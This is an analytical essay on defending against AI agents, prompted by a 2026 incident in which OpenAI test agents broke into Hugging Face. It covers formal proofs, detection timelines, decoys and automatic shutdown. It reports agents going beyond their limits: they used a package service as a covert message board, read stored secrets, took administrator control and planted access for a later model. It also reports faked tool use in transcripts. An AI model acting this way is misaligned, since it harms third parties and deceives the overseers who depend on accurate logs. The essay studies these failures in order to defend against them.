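Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, from October 2026, describes a project in which its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. This greatly expands what an operator can reasonably ask for.

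The proofs still cover only what someone chose to specify. One shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error. That proof applies only to programs that run one task at a time, on inputs up to a set size.

A program can also be free of memory errors and still do the wrong thing. Agents were first able to use OpenAI's package service as a message board because its settings allowed it to accept files from them, and a proof of memory safety would not have prevented this. To prove isolation, the laboratory would need to show that nothing one sandbox sends can change what another receives, which was not true of that service. The sandbox also depends on a kernel, a hypervisor, firmware and firewall rules, and a proof about one library covers none of them. Authentication relies on cryptography as well, and in December 2026 Anthropic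 and OpenAI announced new mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Proofs therefore seem most useful for small, fixed components that everything else relies on, such as the program that enforces an allowlist. Operators can also use software to check their network rules for forbidden paths, which would catch more of the mistakes made in 2026 than proofs about memory would.

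### Detection and the time available

An operator stops an intrusion in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to shut down < time the attacker needs.

Jeff Brown, another adviser to IANS, calculates that the attacking agents at Hugging Face went from one compromised machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI responded to the alert of 19 July fairly quickly by ordinary standards, but its timeline shows that much had already happened by then.

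| 19 July, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |

The response took five and a half hours. Under OpenAI's new targets, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI had not yet applied the targets in a comparable incident when it announced them.

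Faster alerts are useful only if people act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what their models can do. IANS recommends deciding in advance which behaviour counts as an incident, such as scanning a network or using somebody else's credentials, and what staff must then do. Such a rule would have directly addressed the June decision to let the test continue.

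Detection also needs accurate records. Cotra reports that about 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators studied contained faked tool use, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if they concern different logs. Either way, an alarm is safer if it relies on network and system records that the agent can't write to.

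### AI-assisted defence and models that refuse

An attacker that produces thousands of events in a weekend overwhelms manual analysis. One person spending 30 seconds on each of the 17,000 events Hugging Face recorded would need about 142 hours to read them all. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, explains that each of the agents' initial probes also fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because a language model helped it connect the probes.

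According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, understand how an attacker might combine them, and repair them at machine speed. Hugging Face's experience supports part of this, but it is one company with unusual expertise in AI, and the agents had already reached several clusters.

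That experience also exposed a weakness in relying on commercial models for defence. The providers' filters blocked Hugging Face's forensic work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, while the attacking agents faced no such limits. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

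Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run on their own machines, which also keeps attack data, and any credentials in it, inside the organisation. Lee adds that a provider's process for granting exceptions is no substitute for a tested model. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends checking that the chosen model can analyse malicious code, and rehearsing an investigation in which the usual model refuses to help.

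This advice is sound, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Any open-weight model that helps investigators is also available to attackers. If providers relaxed their filters for everyone who claimed to be an investigator, attackers could get past the filters by making the same claim. Providers could verify security teams in advance, but large companies would qualify more easily than small platforms, which need the help more.

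Defenders also have to decide how far to trust their analysis of an attack. Cotra and the other investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. Sabin reports that the investigators don't believe this agent deceived them but can't confirm this. At Hugging Face, fragments of benchmark code were indistinguishable from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee writes that the team therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

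Decoys, such as fake credentials, are a simpler way to detect an attacker. A fake credential has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is a reliable sign of trouble. Lee argues that agents can't easily tell decoys from real systems. If so, their habit of trying every key they find would expose them. Lee also helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing, which recommends decoys, so the two sources are not fully independent. Neither measures how often decoys catch an agent.

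### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI is developing tools that can halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or task. It is also working on a system that ends a test if staff don't respond to an urgent alert within a short time. Under the old arrangement, a test continued unless somebody stopped it.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an independent emergency shutdown for the riskiest agents. An agent that has taken over the management plane could disable a shutdown that depended on it. Lee also recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown, so that responders don't have to debate it during an incident.

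The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent jobs a day, one job in 100,000 seriously exceeds its task, and a monitor stops every such job but also stops one harmless job in 1,000. Over ten days, the monitor stops one dangerous job and about 100 harmless ones. Engineers who keep losing harmless jobs will press for a less sensitive monitor.

How much this matters depends on how disruptive it is to stop a job. Restarting a short test in a disposable sandbox causes little disruption, so a laboratory can automate that decision and accept many mistakes. Stopping a training run on thousands of accelerators is much more disruptive. Training can be dangerous too, since OpenAI's agents first used the package service as a message board during training. A laboratory could cut off a training job's network access automatically and let a person decide whether to end the job.

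Automatic shutdown mainly helps an operator control its own agents. Hugging Face, for example, could not end OpenAI's test. A platform under attack can disconnect its own machines, but that may interrupt service to customers, and an attacker who learns what triggers the disconnection can set it off to take the platform offline. A shutdown also doesn't remove what the agents have planted, such as the signing material that let a later OpenAI model regain administrator access.

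### The cost to research speed

Most of these measures slow researchers down. A read-only package store makes them wait for software, a microVM takes longer to start than a process, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. OpenAI says its old environment balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Some jobs needed packages or web pages, and the shared services supplied them with little effort.

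The incident also delayed research. OpenAI stopped work on the research model and paused some other training for about two weeks. It chose to reauthorise work job by job, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests to resume. Two weeks is 3.8 per cent of a year. If stricter controls slowed the affected research by 2 per cent and prevented one such pause a year, they would save more time than they took. If they slowed it by 10 per cent, they would have to prevent nearly three pauses a year to make up the lost time. No laboratory has published a figure for the slowdown, so this comparison can't show whether stricter controls would save time overall.

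The burden of these controls also depends on where an operator applies them. Hacking tests of unreleased models with their safeguards off are a small part of a laboratory's work but among the most dangerous. Removing network access from these tests and making the researchers who run them wait for software packages would slow few people. Applying the same rules to every researcher would be far more burdensome and add less protection, although a shared credential or service can quickly connect an ordinary job to a dangerous one.

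The laboratory's lost time is an incomplete measure because much of the harm fell on others. Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers after a test from which it gained nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal to make companies liable would move such costs to the laboratory that caused them. A company that accepts a slowdown alone may also fall behind its rivals, an obstacle that uniform rules of the kind Cotra wants would address.
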